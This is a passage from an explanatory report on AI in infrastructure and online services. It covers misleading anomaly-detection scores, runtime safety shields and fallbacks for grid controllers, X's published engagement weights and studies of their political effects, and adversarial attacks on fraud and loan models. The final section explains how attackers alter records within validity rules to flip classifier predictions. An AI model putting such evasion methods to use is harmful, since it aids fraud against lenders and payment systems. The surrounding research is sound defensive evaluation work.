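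Operators can also lose skills during long periods without trouble. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automation leaves people to handle the hardest situations while taking away the routine work that kept them in practice. CISA and its partners expect AI to have the same effect, and they recommend that staff keep up their manual skills and learn to check a model against other evidence, such as a separate temperature sensor or the sound of a machine. In New York, auditors who examined utilities' use of AI saw a risk in the utilities' "growing dependency" on it, according to a headline in Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*.

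### How a random detector gets a high score

A company choosing a detector may start with published test results, many of which use a scoring rule that greatly inflates them.

Most of these results are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall into one number:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A fault or attack in a plant usually lasts for many readings. Under a rule called point adjustment, a detector that flags any one of those readings gets credit for all of them. *Anomaly Detection for Multivariate Time Series on Large-scale Fluid Handling Plant* (2022) defends the rule as realistic because plant operators need the detector to catch the event, and it matters little how many times the score crosses the threshold.

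A detector can catch a long event purely by chance. Suppose it ignores its input and fires at random on 5% of readings. The probability that it misses all 100 readings of an event is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6%, so it has a 99.4% chance of "detecting" the event. The table shows its expected results on 10,000 readings that include 12 attacks of 100 readings each.

| | Attack readings credited | False positives | Precision | Recall | F1 |
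|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without point adjustment | 60 of 1,200 | 440 | 12% | 5% | 0.07 |
| With point adjustment | 1,193 of 1,200 | 440 | 73% | 99.4% | 0.84 |

Longer attacks make the effect stronger. If the same 1,200 readings formed three attacks of 400 each, a detector that flagged only 1% of readings at random would score about 0.96.

*Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-series Anomaly Detection* (2021) showed that random scores could match the best published detectors under this rule. *Position* (Sarfraz, Chen and colleagues, 2024) repeated the comparison on several datasets, including SWaT and WADI. SWaT comes from a small but realistic water treatment plant in Singapore. Researchers ran the plant normally for seven days, then attacked it 36 times over four days. WADI comes from a similar water distribution system. The table gives F1 scores for three published neural networks,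 a random detector and principal component analysis (PCA). PCA is a much older method that learns how sensor readings usually vary together and flags those that don't fit.

| Detector | SWaT, adjusted | SWaT, unadjusted | WADI, adjusted | WADI, unadjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anomaly Transformer | 0.941 | 0.765 | 0.560 | 0.209 |
| GDN | 0.866 | 0.810 | 0.767 | 0.347 |
| TranAD | 0.865 | 0.799 | 0.671 | 0.340 |
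| PCA | 0.895 | 0.833 | 0.621 | 0.501 |
| Random | 0.963 | 0.218 | 0.783 | 0.101 |

The random detector beats everything else on both datasets with adjustment, but it comes last without adjustment, and PCA comes first. A detector that flagged every reading would also score 0.218 on SWaT, because about 12% of the readings belong to attacks. When Sarfraz and colleagues replaced GDN and TranAD with simple linear approximations, the unadjusted scores on SWaT hardly changed. All these scores use the threshold that worked best on the test data, which the operators of a real plant would not know in advance.

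### Better measures and newer results

Several replacements still credit whole events but make it harder to get the credit by luck. PA%K gives credit only if the detector flags at least K% of the event. With K set to 20, the random detector that fires 5% of the time has about a one in ten million chance of being credited with a 100-reading event. *Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023) also describes a rule that counts an event only if the detector flags it within a fixed number of readings after it begins. This suits plants because an alarm at the end of a ten-hour attack is of little use.

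*Did We Actually Fix It?* (Lyu, 2026) tested the replacement measures by scoring random detectors on 250 data series, none of them from SWaT. A random detector succeeded on a series if it reached 90% of the best real detector's score. With one attempt, it succeeded on at most 11% of the series under any of the new measures. But researchers often run a method many times and may report only the best result. When Lyu kept the best of 41 random attempts, the success rate was 98% under affiliation-F1, a measure that rewards alarms close in time to the event, and 60% or more under measures based on ROC-AUC. It was only 6% to 14% under PA%K and most measures based on precision and recall.

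Recent papers still differ on whether to use point adjustment. *DARTs* (2025), which introduces a new detector, uses it for all its results, while *PhaseNet++* (2026) avoids it. *Information-Theoretic Digital Twins for Stealthy Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (2026) reports an F1 of 0.832 on SWaT, almost the same as PCA's unadjusted 0.833, though the two tests may have prepared and scored the data differently. Sarfraz's team also considers the SWaT dataset flawed and wants researchers to stop using it.

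A detector can usually score attacks above normal operation and still be useless as an alarm. Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Detection Fail?*, examined five detectors on SWaT, WADI and a third industrial dataset, HAI, without point adjustment. They converted each detector's prediction errors into a common kind of score and set the threshold so that 1% of the normal training readings would exceed it. On SWaT's test data, four of the five detectors then flagged about 80% of the normal readings. Three of those four still had ROC-AUCs between 0.81 and 0.85, so they usually gave attacks higher scores than normal operation. But the scores for normal operation had risen so much since training that the alarm would have sounded most of the time.

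One fix is to let the threshold follow recent data. With a threshold based on a moving 12-hour window, one of the four detectors flagged only 3.3% of normal readings and still caught 71% of attack readings. But with a moving baseline, a detector can also learn to treat an attack as normal, and one attack in SWaT lasts about ten hours. When Shi and colleagues regularly updated the baseline of the one detector that had not needed it, its ROC-AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.52, barely better than chance.

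An engineer can avoid many of these problems by asking a supplier how many separate events the detector caught, how long each took to detect, and how many false alarms operators got per day at a threshold chosen before the test. The answers should come from the plant's own recordings, ideally from a later season than the training data.

### How a safety shield works

A false alarm wastes an operator's time, but a bad command can overload a power line. When a learned model issues commands, engineers can put a safety shield between the model and the equipment. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, 2026) tests such a shield on simulated grids.

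At each step, the learned controller proposes an action, such as disconnecting a line to redirect power. The shield then simulates the grid one step ahead and calculates each line's loading, the power it carries as a share of its limit. If every line would stay within its limit, the action goes ahead. Otherwise, the shield replaces it with a fallback, which in the simplest version is to do nothing. For example, if disconnecting line A would raise the loading of line B from 0.80 to 1.05, the shield leaves line A connected.

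The controller learns by trial and error, without any information about the shield, so engineers can replace the controller without redesigning the shield. Malik tested three versions on a small grid after forcing a line out of service, with 20 runs of up to 200 steps each.

| Controller | Average steps survived | Average peak loading | Average vetoes per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned controller alone | 50 | 1.21 | 0 |
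| Learned controller with shield | 158 | 1.14 | 23.6 |
| Two-level controller with shield | 200 | 0.85 | 0.25 |

The shield tripled survival time, but the average peak loading was still 1.14, above the limit of 1. This result contradicts the paper's claim that safety is a "runtime invariant", a condition that always holds while the system runs. A shield of this kind blocks actions that would cause an overload, but it can't prevent an overload caused by the failed line itself, and doing nothing won't remove one.

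A strict veto can even block actions that would help. Suppose an outage has pushed a line to 1.10, and the controller proposes an action that would bring it down to 1.02. The shield would reject the action because 1.02 is over the limit, and the line would stay at 1.10. A better rule would compare each action with doing nothing and allow any that reduces the overload.

The two-level controller, which picks from a short list of simple actions, did best, but the shield intervened only once in every four runs, so most of the improvement over the other shielded controller probably came from the controller itself. The stress test doesn't include the two-level controller without a shield, so it can't confirm this. On a larger grid with no forced outage, the plain learned controller survived all 200 steps with an average peak of 0.88, about the same as the full system's 0.87.

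These numbers also need independent checking, because the paper gives the loading limit as 1.0 in one place and 0.98 in another, and describes two different fallbacks. It still contains a drafting note about replacing its charts.

Any such shield depends on the accuracy of its simulation. Malik acknowledges that using one on a real grid would require a fast and reliable model of the grid, and that looking one step ahead can miss overloads that build up slowly. The simulation also needs current data on which lines are in service. On the day of the 2003 blackout, the regional tool went wrong because its information about a line was outdated. An attacker who falsifies sensor data could cause the same kind of error in a shield.

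### Designing the fallback

In their December 2025 guidance, CISA and its eight partner agencies assume that AI components will sometimes fail. They ask operators to record a known good state, a configuration and range of behaviour known to be safe, so that staff can tell when to restore the system from a backup. They also ask operators to set thresholds at which a plant returns to conventional automation or manual control.

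A hypothetical water company might let a model set its pump speeds to save electricity. The company could hand control back to its old controller whenever the tank is less than 60% full, the model takes more than two seconds to respond, or two level sensors disagree by more than 5%. It should probably also require an engineer's approval before the model takes over again, because control could otherwise switch back and forth every few minutes while the tank hovers around 60%.

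An old controller kept as a fallback must not depend on whatever has just failed. FirstEnergy's backup server was useless because it took over the alarm program in its stalled state. The fallback must also cope with the state the model leaves the plant in, which may be one the old controller never produced. Engineers can test this by switching the model off at awkward moments, first on a test rig and then, where safe, in the plant.

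The agencies prefer one-way data flows, in which the plant sends readings to the AI system but the system has no permanent connection back. Someone who breaks into the AI system then can't use it to reach the pumps. This works well for a model that predicts maintenance needs, because a person can read its advice and act on it. A model that controls the pumps has to send commands back, so it can't have the same protection.

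Operators should also log the inputs, outputs and times of a model's decisions, and give the model its own identity in the logs so that investigators can distinguish its actions from those of staff and other machines. This would address the problem the expert described to Wilden. CISA and its partners want suppliers to issue a warning if they learn that a product can give improper advice, and to provide a way for the plant to switch its AI features off.

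The guidance is voluntary, though operators of critical infrastructure may also face binding rules. The agencies understandably set no figures for any of these thresholds, since a dam and a railway have little in common, but this means a company could technically follow all the advice and still set thresholds too loose to help.

### When there is no time to ask a person

The agencies' advice to keep a person in the loop for active AI is hard to follow when some controls must act within seconds. Park and colleagues measured frequency fluctuations over the first ten seconds after a line failure because grid operators usually need about that long to issue new commands. A controller designed to act in those ten seconds would miss them if it waited for approval.

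Protective relays have long disconnected faulty power lines in a fraction of a second, without human approval. Engineers accept this because a relay follows a fixed rule that they can test in advance, whereas a learned controller may respond unpredictably to situations outside its training data.

How much a person can do depends on the time available. In 2003, FirstEnergy's operators had about an hour between the loss of the first of the three lines and the start of the uncontrollable cascade. They could have reduced the load on the remaining lines if they had known what was happening. Once the cascade began, it spread too fast for people to respond. A model that gives an early warning leaves people time to decide what to do. For actions that take seconds, people can only set the shield's limits and the conditions for switching to the fallback beforehand, then review the logs afterwards.

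A learned controller for such fast actions should therefore have to meet a stricter standard than a forecasting tool. CISA and its partners advise companies to check first whether an established technology already meets the need, and the NSA (2025), one of the partners, says to add AI only where the benefits clearly outweigh the risks. For a grid controller, this means comparing it with the best existing automatic controls on the same simulated outages, with some sensors giving wrong readings. Malik's study compares learned controllers mainly with one another, and Park's compares its controller with no control.

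## What does ranking by predicted engagement get wrong?

Engineers can check whether a grid controller kept every power line below its limit. Nobody has an equally clear test for a good social media feed, so companies rank posts by how people react to them, which they can count. A feed built this way can serve its users badly even when every prediction behind it is right.

### How the weights decide the order

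The usual formula is a weighted sum:

score = w₁ × p₁ + w₂ × p₂ + … + wₙ × pₙ

Each p is the predicted probability that a particular user will react to the post in a particular way, such as liking or replying to it. Each w is a weight the company chooses. Some terms replace the probability with an expected amount, such as the number of seconds the user will spend on the post. Reactions the company wants to avoid get negative weights.

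In August 2026 X published the weights it was using. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, lists the main ones.

| Predicted reaction | Weight |
|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 |
| Follow the author | 4 |
| Reply, quote or send by private message | 5 |
| Copy the link | 20 |
| Block the author | −31.2 |
| Tap "not interested" | −43.2 |
| Mute the author | −58.8 |
| Report the post | −234 |

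The next table applies four of these weights to three invented posts. The last column repeats the calculation with a reply weight of 1 instead of 5.

| Post | Like | Reply | Copy link | "Not interested" | Score, reply weight 5 | Score, reply weight 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friend's holiday photo | 12% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.087 | 0.047 |
| Political argument | 6% | 3% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.134 | 0.014 |
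| Bicycle repair guide | 5% | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.102 | 0.086 |

With X's weights, the political argument ranks first. Its score is 0.06 × 0.5 + 0.03 × 5 + 0.002 × 20 − 0.002 × 43.2, and predicted replies contribute more than two thirds of the positive part. With the lower reply weight, it ranks last, even though the predictions are the same.

The weights multiply the probability that one particular viewer will react, not the number of people who have already reacted. Social Media Today described them as points per action, and some people wrongly concluded that one report cancels 468 likes, because 234 divided by 0.5 is 468. X added a note to the code explaining that a report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like. For a typical post, then, the report term subtracts less than half of what the like term adds.

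After computing the sum, X multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the user doesn't follow by 0.75, according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk-through of the code. If the political argument came from such an account, its score would drop to 0.100, just below that of a repair guide from a followed account. X also raises the reply weight from 5 to 20 for original posts when the author and the user follow each other.

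### How often the weights change

No experiment can establish the correct value of a reply, and X has changed the weight it uses several times. When the company, then called Twitter, first published its formula in 2023, a reply had 27 times the weight of a retweet, according to CSMaP's *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*. A later version, described in ernests's *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works*, gave replies a weight of 13.5. By August 2026, the weight was 5.

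Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, which covers releases up to about the end of November, reports that the weight for "not interested" has since gone from −43.2 to −55.72 and the weight for a like from 0.5 to 0.708. The penalty has become milder relative to a like, since it was worth 86 likes in August and is worth 79 now. It has grown from 2.2 to 2.8 times the weight of a copied link, which is still 20.

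X has also started labeling posts that fish for replies, shares or clicks. A post with the reply label is supposed to get no credit for its predicted replies. Mick could not confirm that this rule is in force, because one of the switches that control it is missing from the public code. Outsiders also can't check that X runs the code it publishes. In October, Elon Musk announced two more changes to the feed. Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm* presents them as a move away from relying mainly on likes, reposts and replies.

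Most of what outsiders know about other companies' formulas is older. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) cites a report from December 2021 that TikTok predicted how long users would watch a video and whether they would like it or comment. Documents leaked from Facebook in the same year showed that a formula from 2018 gave a like 1 point, a simple reshare 5 and a substantial comment 30. YouTube wrote in 2021 that it also asked viewers in surveys whether videos had been worth their time, and trained a model to predict the answers. Weights change so often that these figures are a poor guide to the feeds of 2026, but the leaked Facebook formula and X's first one both gave heavy weight to replies and comments.

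### Why accurate predictions can produce a poor feed

In the invented example, the political argument would still come first even if every probability were exactly right. The formula gives a 3% chance of a reply the same credit whether the user would thank the author or insult them. Suppose a user replies to 5% of the posts that annoy them and 1% of the posts they enjoy. A model that learned this pattern perfectly would give annoying posts five times as much credit for replies. A less accurate model that couldn't tell the two kinds apart would give them equal credit, and the user might well prefer its feed.

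The value of a post also depends on what surrounds it. X's model scores each post separately, so ten posts about the same scandal could all get high scores. X tries to correct this by reordering the top posts to make neighbouring ones less alike, which slightly lowers the total predicted engagement.

In February 2023, Milli and colleagues compared Twitter users' revealed preferences (what they do) with their stated preferences (what they say they want). They recruited 806 American users through a crowd-working site and had them install a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person. At the same time, the researchers used Twitter's API to fetch the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. The participants then answered questions about all of these tweets in random order, including whether they wanted to see tweets like each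 one.

The table gives the difference between the algorithm's tweets and the chronological ones in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much the answers varied within the chronological feed. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one.

| Outcome | Algorithmic minus chronological feed |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 |
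| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 |
| Hostility to the author's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about their own political opponents | −0.17 |
| Wanted to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanted to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

Participants in the study slightly preferred the algorithm's tweets overall, but the political tweets it chose were angrier than they wanted. Twitter's own tests had found that people spent more time on the platform with the algorithm, but measuring only time spent would not have revealed this problem.

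The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general, and rating about twenty tweets in a row is unlike scrolling through a feed. People may also describe themselves as more high-minded than they are. But Milli and colleagues also used a language model, GPT-4, to judge the content of the tweets, and its judgments showed the same pattern of anger and hostility as the participants' answers.

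Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a later study in which researchers surveyed 715 X users about 19 basic values, such as humility and hedonism, then checked which of these values the posts in their feeds expressed. The algorithm was more likely to amplify posts that conflicted with a user's values than posts that matched them. The researchers' explanation is that people often respond to posts because they disagree with them, and the system counts the response as interest.

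### The 2020 election experiments and the dispute over them

Seeing angrier posts doesn't necessarily make people angrier about politics. Meta and outside academics ran the largest experiments on this question on Facebook and Instagram, which Meta owns, during the 2020 US election. The results appeared in 2023.

Guess and colleagues gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed instead of the usual algorithmic one for three months. About 23,000 people took part on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram. Those with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources, and on Facebook they saw fewer uncivil ones. Their political attitudes and affective polarisation, which is how much more warmly people feel about their own party than about the other one, did not detectably change. Polarisation also did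 not detectably change in two related Facebook experiments, one that removed reshared posts and one that cut posts from like-minded sources by about a third.

Bagchi and colleagues objected in 2024 that Meta had made emergency changes to its algorithm around the election. They estimated that misinformation's share of the news users saw fell by at least 24%. The algorithmic feed in the experiment therefore contained less misinformation than usual for part of the three months, which could have made the algorithm look less harmful than it normally is. Guess and colleagues defended their findings in a reply.

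The objection limits the result but does not overturn it. The experiment measured what happened when people stopped using the algorithm Meta was running at the time, which included the emergency changes. Those changes make it risky to apply the findings to an ordinary month, especially those about untrustworthy sources. They are a weaker reason to doubt the finding on polarisation, because Bagchi and colleagues studied what appeared in feeds, not how people's attitudes changed.

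A more basic limit is that experiments like these change only a few people's feeds. If ranking rewards angry posts, people may learn to write more of them, and those posts then appear in chronological feeds too. Milli and colleagues point out that neither their study nor the Facebook experiment can measure this effect.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, suggest another reason why the Facebook experiment found no effect. The experiment switched the algorithm off for people who were already used to it, and the algorithm might already have affected them by then.

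In the summer of 2023, the researchers randomly assigned 4,965 American X users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. They did this without X's cooperation. Before the experiment, 76% of the participants had used the algorithmic feed and 24% the chronological one, so the researchers could separately measure the effects of switching the algorithm on and switching it off. The effects below are in standard deviations.

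| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 (not significant) |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 (not significant) |
| Belief that investigating Trump was unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 (not significant) |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 (not significant) |
| Partisanship and affective polarisation | 0.00 (not significant) | 0.00 (not significant) |

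These effects are small but not trivial. Among people who had used the chronological feed, about 25% of those who switched to the algorithm thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable, compared with about 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. A shortage of participants can't explain why switching the algorithm off had no effect, because that part of the experiment had three times as many people as the part that switched it on.

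The most likely explanation is that the algorithm changed whom people followed. Of those who switched it on, 11.7% followed at least one of the conservative accounts the researchers tracked, compared with 8.0% of those who didn't. When people return to a chronological feed, they keep seeing posts from the accounts they follow. However, the participants had chosen their own original feeds, and those on the chronological feed were slightly older and better educated. The researchers adjusted for such differences, but the two groups may also have differed in ways that nobody measured.

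Gauthier and colleagues also compared the content of the two feeds. Conservative posts were about 20% more common in the algorithmic feed and liberal posts about 3% more common, while posts from news organisations were 58% less common. Engagement weights may not have caused this tilt. The experiment compared the whole algorithm with no algorithm, so it can't separate the effect of predicting reactions from the effects of X's other rules. The results also come from one platform over one summer, about a year before Musk endorsed Trump.

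### Moving hostile posts up and down

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports a ten-day experiment on X with 1,256 volunteers. A language model identified posts that expressed antidemocratic attitudes or hostility towards the other party, and a browser extension moved those posts up or down in the participants' feeds. The experiment changed only the ranking of these posts, whereas turning off an algorithm changes many things at once.

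People who saw fewer of these posts felt warmer towards the other party, and people who saw more felt colder. The shift was about two points on a 100-point scale. Seeing more of them also made people sadder and angrier straight away.

This fits with the lack of any effect on polarisation in the other experiments. A chronological feed removes some hostile posts but adds others, along with more news, and the effects may cancel out. The experiment gives good evidence that hostile posts affect how people feel about their opponents for a few days. It gives little evidence about whether the change would last for months, and two points would be a modest change even if it did.

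### Young users' wellbeing

Gauthier and colleagues found no effect on wellbeing from switching the feed in either direction, but their participants' average age was about 50. The question matters most for teenagers, and the best-known experiments and natural experiments on young people test access to social media, not how it ranks posts.

Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022) studied Facebook's gradual spread across American colleges from 2004 and found that its arrival worsened students' mental health by about 0.085 standard deviations. This is some of the strongest evidence that a social network can harm young adults. But Facebook had no ranked feed for most of that period, so the harm probably came from something else, such as students comparing themselves with classmates.

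Allcott and colleagues later paid people to leave Facebook or Instagram for six weeks before the 2020 election. Leaving Instagram improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.041 standard deviations, and women under 25 seemed to account for most of the gain. Participants who left Instagram gave up its ranking, photos and messages, and the time they spent on them, so the experiment can't show which of these changes caused the improvement.

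A chronological feed might still help teenagers, for instance if ranking leads some of them to see post after post about dieting. Average effects can hide serious harm to a few people. A trial that varied only the teenagers' feeds would be a much better test, if it followed the most vulnerable users closely and could be stopped early.

### Asking people what they want

The most direct fix is to include people's stated preferences in the ranking formula. A company could survey a small share of its users, train a model to predict how likely a user is to say they want more posts like a given one, and add that probability to the post's score.

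Suppose the predictions are 50% for the holiday photo, 20% for the political argument and 70% for the repair guide, and the new term has a weight of 0.2. With the reply weight still at 5, the scores become 0.187, 0.174 and 0.242. The argument drops from first place to last, even though the company still takes every like and reply into account. But the company now has to choose another weight, and 0.1 would have left the argument ahead of the photo.

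Milli and colleagues simulated a feed based only on stated preferences. They kept the ten tweets that each person most wanted to see from the twenty or so that the person had rated. These tweets were less angry and less partisan than those the algorithm chose. But the improvement came almost entirely from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in the algorithm's feed.

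That is a drawback if a feed should expose people to views they don't share. The effect may be smaller on a real platform, which has many more posts to choose from. The engagement algorithm had picked half of the tweets in the simulation, so civil tweets from the other side may have been scarce. The researchers also tried a version that used hostility to break ties between tweets people wanted equally. This version greatly reduced hostile tweets without showing people more from their own side.

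Few people answer surveys, so the company has far less data on stated preferences than on clicks. Those who do answer may not be typical users.

### Giving users controls

Controls let people state their preferences without waiting for a survey. *Twitter showed us its algorithm*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, welcomed the high weight that Twitter's 2023 formula gave to negative feedback, because users could improve their feeds by telling the system what they didn't want. The article also argued that clearer controls would be far better.

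*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) tests a more ambitious approach, in which users set weights on basic human values and the system ranks posts by how strongly they express those values. In two experiments, with 141 and 250 people, participants built feeds that reflected their chosen values and differed substantially from the feeds that engagement ranking produced.

The experiments show that such controls work, but not that many people would use them. In Gauthier's sample, three quarters of participants were on X's default feed even though the alternative was one tap away. Ziv Epstein, who led the study of 715 users and helped develop this approach, warns that ranking by personal values could produce feeds that mostly echo people's tastes.

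### Looking for agreement across groups

Bridging-based ranking favours posts that people on different sides approve of. Suppose 60% of left-leaning users and 10% of right-leaning users approve of one post, while 30% of each group approve of another. If the groups are the same size, the first post has the higher average approval, 35% against 30%. A simple bridging rule could instead multiply the two rates, which would rank the second post higher, with 0.09 against 0.06.

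X already uses bridging in Community Notes, a program in which volunteers write corrections to posts. A note normally appears only if people who have tended to disagree in the past rate it as helpful. Choosing a few accurate notes is a narrower task than ranking a whole feed, so the program's record is only weak evidence that bridging would make a good feed.

Bridging also has a drawback. A small group's complaint about mistreatment may get little approval from everybody else, however justified it is. A strict bridging rule would bury that complaint, and the rule's average results could hide the problem. Adding a modest bridging term to the score would be safer than ranking by bridging alone. Lowering only the posts that express hostility, as Piccardi and colleagues did, is more targeted, but somebody then has to define hostility and check the language model for mistakes.

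### Going back to chronological order

A chronological feed avoids the need to choose engagement weights, and researchers have measured its drawbacks better than those of any other remedy. With it, people used Facebook and Instagram much less and saw more posts from untrustworthy sources. Twitter users slightly preferred the engagement-ranked tweets overall, but they preferred the chronological feed's political tweets. On X, the chronological feed brought back posts from news organisations but didn't reverse the changes in people's opinions.

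A chronological feed also rewards accounts that post often. If somebody follows 200 accounts that post once a day and one that posts 50 times a day, the last fills a fifth of the feed. The user can unfollow it, but most companies would be tempted to limit repeated posts automatically, and would then be choosing weights again.

Companies should keep a chronological feed as an option, because it is easy to offer and lets users and researchers compare it with the algorithmic feed. Making it the default would lose the modest benefit that people reported from ranking, to fix a problem found mainly in political posts. Adding predicted survey answers to the ranking formula and ranking hostile posts lower would address that problem more directly. A company could try both changes on a random group of users for a year and judge the result by what people say about their feeds as well as by how long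 they stay.

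## How well do these systems withstand altered inputs?

Most of the failures described so far happen by accident, but people can also cause them deliberately. Authors benefit from writing whatever a ranking formula rewards, and criminals from learning what a fraud model flags. People who want a particular result search for the cases a system gets wrong, so its error rate on ordinary cases can greatly understate how often they will succeed.

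### Noise, drift and deliberate changes

Inputs also change for reasons unrelated to the system. A clerk mistypes an income, a sensor reading flickers, or customers' habits shift over the years, which causes drift. A deliberate change is different because somebody chooses it for its effect on the result.

Small changes to a model's inputs can affect its score much more when somebody chooses them than when they are random. Suppose a model adds up 100 fields, each measured in standard deviations and given a weight of 0.1. If every field changes by a random amount of up to 0.2 in either direction, most of the changes cancel out and the score typically moves by about 0.12. If somebody changes every field by the full 0.2 and picks the directions so that the effects add up, the score moves by 2, about 17 times as far.

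A good test compares deliberate changes to the input with random ones of the same size. Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026) did this in *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* with three models that classify network traffic as harmless or malicious. One was XGBoost, a widely used gradient-boosted tree program. The others, TabPFN-2.5 and TabICL, are tabular foundation models, which are pretrained on large collections of tables. A user gives such a model labelled example rows and a new case, and it predicts the new case's label without retraining.

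On one dataset, the largest deliberate changes to the inputs altered 64.7% of XGBoost's correct predictions, compared with 26.1% for random changes of the same size. On the other dataset, the largest deliberate changes caused errors in TabICL only 0.6 percentage points more often than random ones did. TabICL was fragile even to random changes on that dataset, and without the comparison its failures would have seemed to result from the attacker's skill.

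*Noise Immunity in In-Context Tabular Learning* (2026) finds that TabPFN remains stable when its data contain random noise or some wrong labels. This is useful to a company with messy records, but it doesn't show how the model would perform if someone altered its inputs to fool it.

### What makes an altered record realistic

Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues (2025), in *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning*, reviewed 53 studies and give the usual definition of an adversarial input. Let x be a record, y its correct label and f the model. An altered record x′ is adversarial if

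‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε and f(x′) ≠ y

The first condition is that the distance between the two records is at most ε, which researchers call the budget. The second is that the model gets the altered record wrong. For the alteration to be the cause, the model must have been right about the original. For example, a fraud detector might catch a payment of €100 but miss the same payment at €101.

Researchers developed this definition for images, where a slight change to every pixel leaves a picture that looks the same, but a slight change to a financial record can produce nonsense. Each value has to be possible, so an age must be a whole number and a card can't be 60% Visa and 40% Mastercard. The fields must also agree with one another. If total debt is the sum of mortgage and card debt, an attacker who changes one of the three must change at least one of the others. Finally, attackers can change only the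 fields they control, such as the income on a loan application.

An altered input used to test a system should also leave the correct answer unchanged. Changing "employed" to "unemployed" on a loan application alters only one field, but if the applicant has lost their job, a lender that then refuses the loan has not made an error.

A test is hard to interpret if it alters inputs in ways that a fraudster may not be able to. In *Foe for Fraud* (2025), Fok, Zeng and colleagues altered fraudulent payments in a public card dataset with a 0.17% fraud rate, and a simple model's recall fell from 0.92 to 0.56. But 28 of the dataset's 30 fields are anonymised mixtures of the original transaction details, and in the printed example each of these fields moved by 2.2. A fraudster can't adjust such mixtures directly, and it's unclear whether any real payment would produce that combination. The result shows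 that the model is sensitive to altered inputs, but not that a criminal could exploit this.

### Three ways to test the same model

Zeng and colleagues built their benchmark, published in August 2026, to measure how much these requirements affect the results. It uses the same card payments, along with online payments, simulated card payments, and loans from the American lender Lending Club. The loan data concern default rather than fraud, but they suit the question well because borrowers supply some fields and institutions supply the rest. The models are a small neural network, XGBoost, and an ensemble that averages the predictions of those two and a simpler model.

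The researchers compared three protocols. The first only limits the size of the changes, to a tenth of a standard deviation for each numerical field. The second makes the same changes and then discards every altered record that breaks a rule. The third applies the rules while it alters the record, and one of its two versions also freezes the fields that an attacker couldn't change.

One of the rules for loans is the standard formula for the monthly payment. For a loan of L at a monthly interest rate r over t months, it is

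payment = L × r × (1 + r)ᵗ / ((1 + r)ᵗ − 1)

A $10,000 loan at 1% a month over 36 months has a monthly payment of $332.14. If somebody lowers the amount to $9,500, the payment must fall to $315.54, or the record is invalid.

The table gives the neural network's results under a white-box attack, in which the attacker knows the model's inner workings. The last three columns show how many altered records were valid and changed the model's prediction, averaged over three runs.

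| Dataset | PR-AUC, unaltered | PR-AUC, altered without rules | Invalid records discarded afterwards | Rules built in | Rules built in, other fields frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card payments | 0.683 | 0.598 | 0.0 | not tested | not tested |
| Online payments | 0.433 | 0.075 | 0.0 | 93.7 | 4.3 |
| Lending Club loans | 0.308 | 0.105 | 3.7 | 2,071.0 | 2,832.3 |
| Simulated card payments | 0.626 | 0.005 | 0.0 | 17.0 | 13.0 |

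The loan model looked almost impossible to fool when invalid records were discarded after the attack, with only 3.7 successes on average. When the attack followed the validity rules from the start and kept the other fields fixed, it averaged 2,832.3 successes, about a tenth of the roughly 27,000 loans in the test set. The first test measured how rarely an attacker who ignores the rules produces a valid record by luck, but a real applicant has every reason to follow them.

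Freezing the fields that only an institution can fill in increased the number of successful attacks on the loan data. Under the third protocol, the attack changed about 2,830 predictions with or without the freeze. Without it, about a quarter of the records whose predictions changed broke some other rule, probably because the attack had altered those fields. Freezing them removed the violations, and the attack could still change just as many predictions by altering only the fields left to the borrower.

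On the online payments, freezing fields had the opposite effect. Successful attacks fell from 93.7 to 4.3, and the PR-AUC under attack was 0.412, almost as high as on unaltered payments. Zeng and colleagues explain that the model's predictions depended mostly on fields outside the attacker's control. This suggests that fraud detectors can be defended by basing the score as far as possible on information that attackers can't change. But the result is only as reliable as the list of frozen fields, because a fraudster who takes over an old customer's account inherits its good history without editing it.

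These counts have other weaknesses. They include every changed prediction, so some may be good loans that the model now rated as risky, which no borrower would want. The zeros for card payments mean little, because each run's test set contained only about ten frauds. On the two other payment datasets, repairing an invalid category always restores the original one, because the budget of 0.1 is too small to turn a 0 into a 1. The benchmark therefore doesn't test what happens when a fraudster switches to a different type of card.

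### Comparing models and defences

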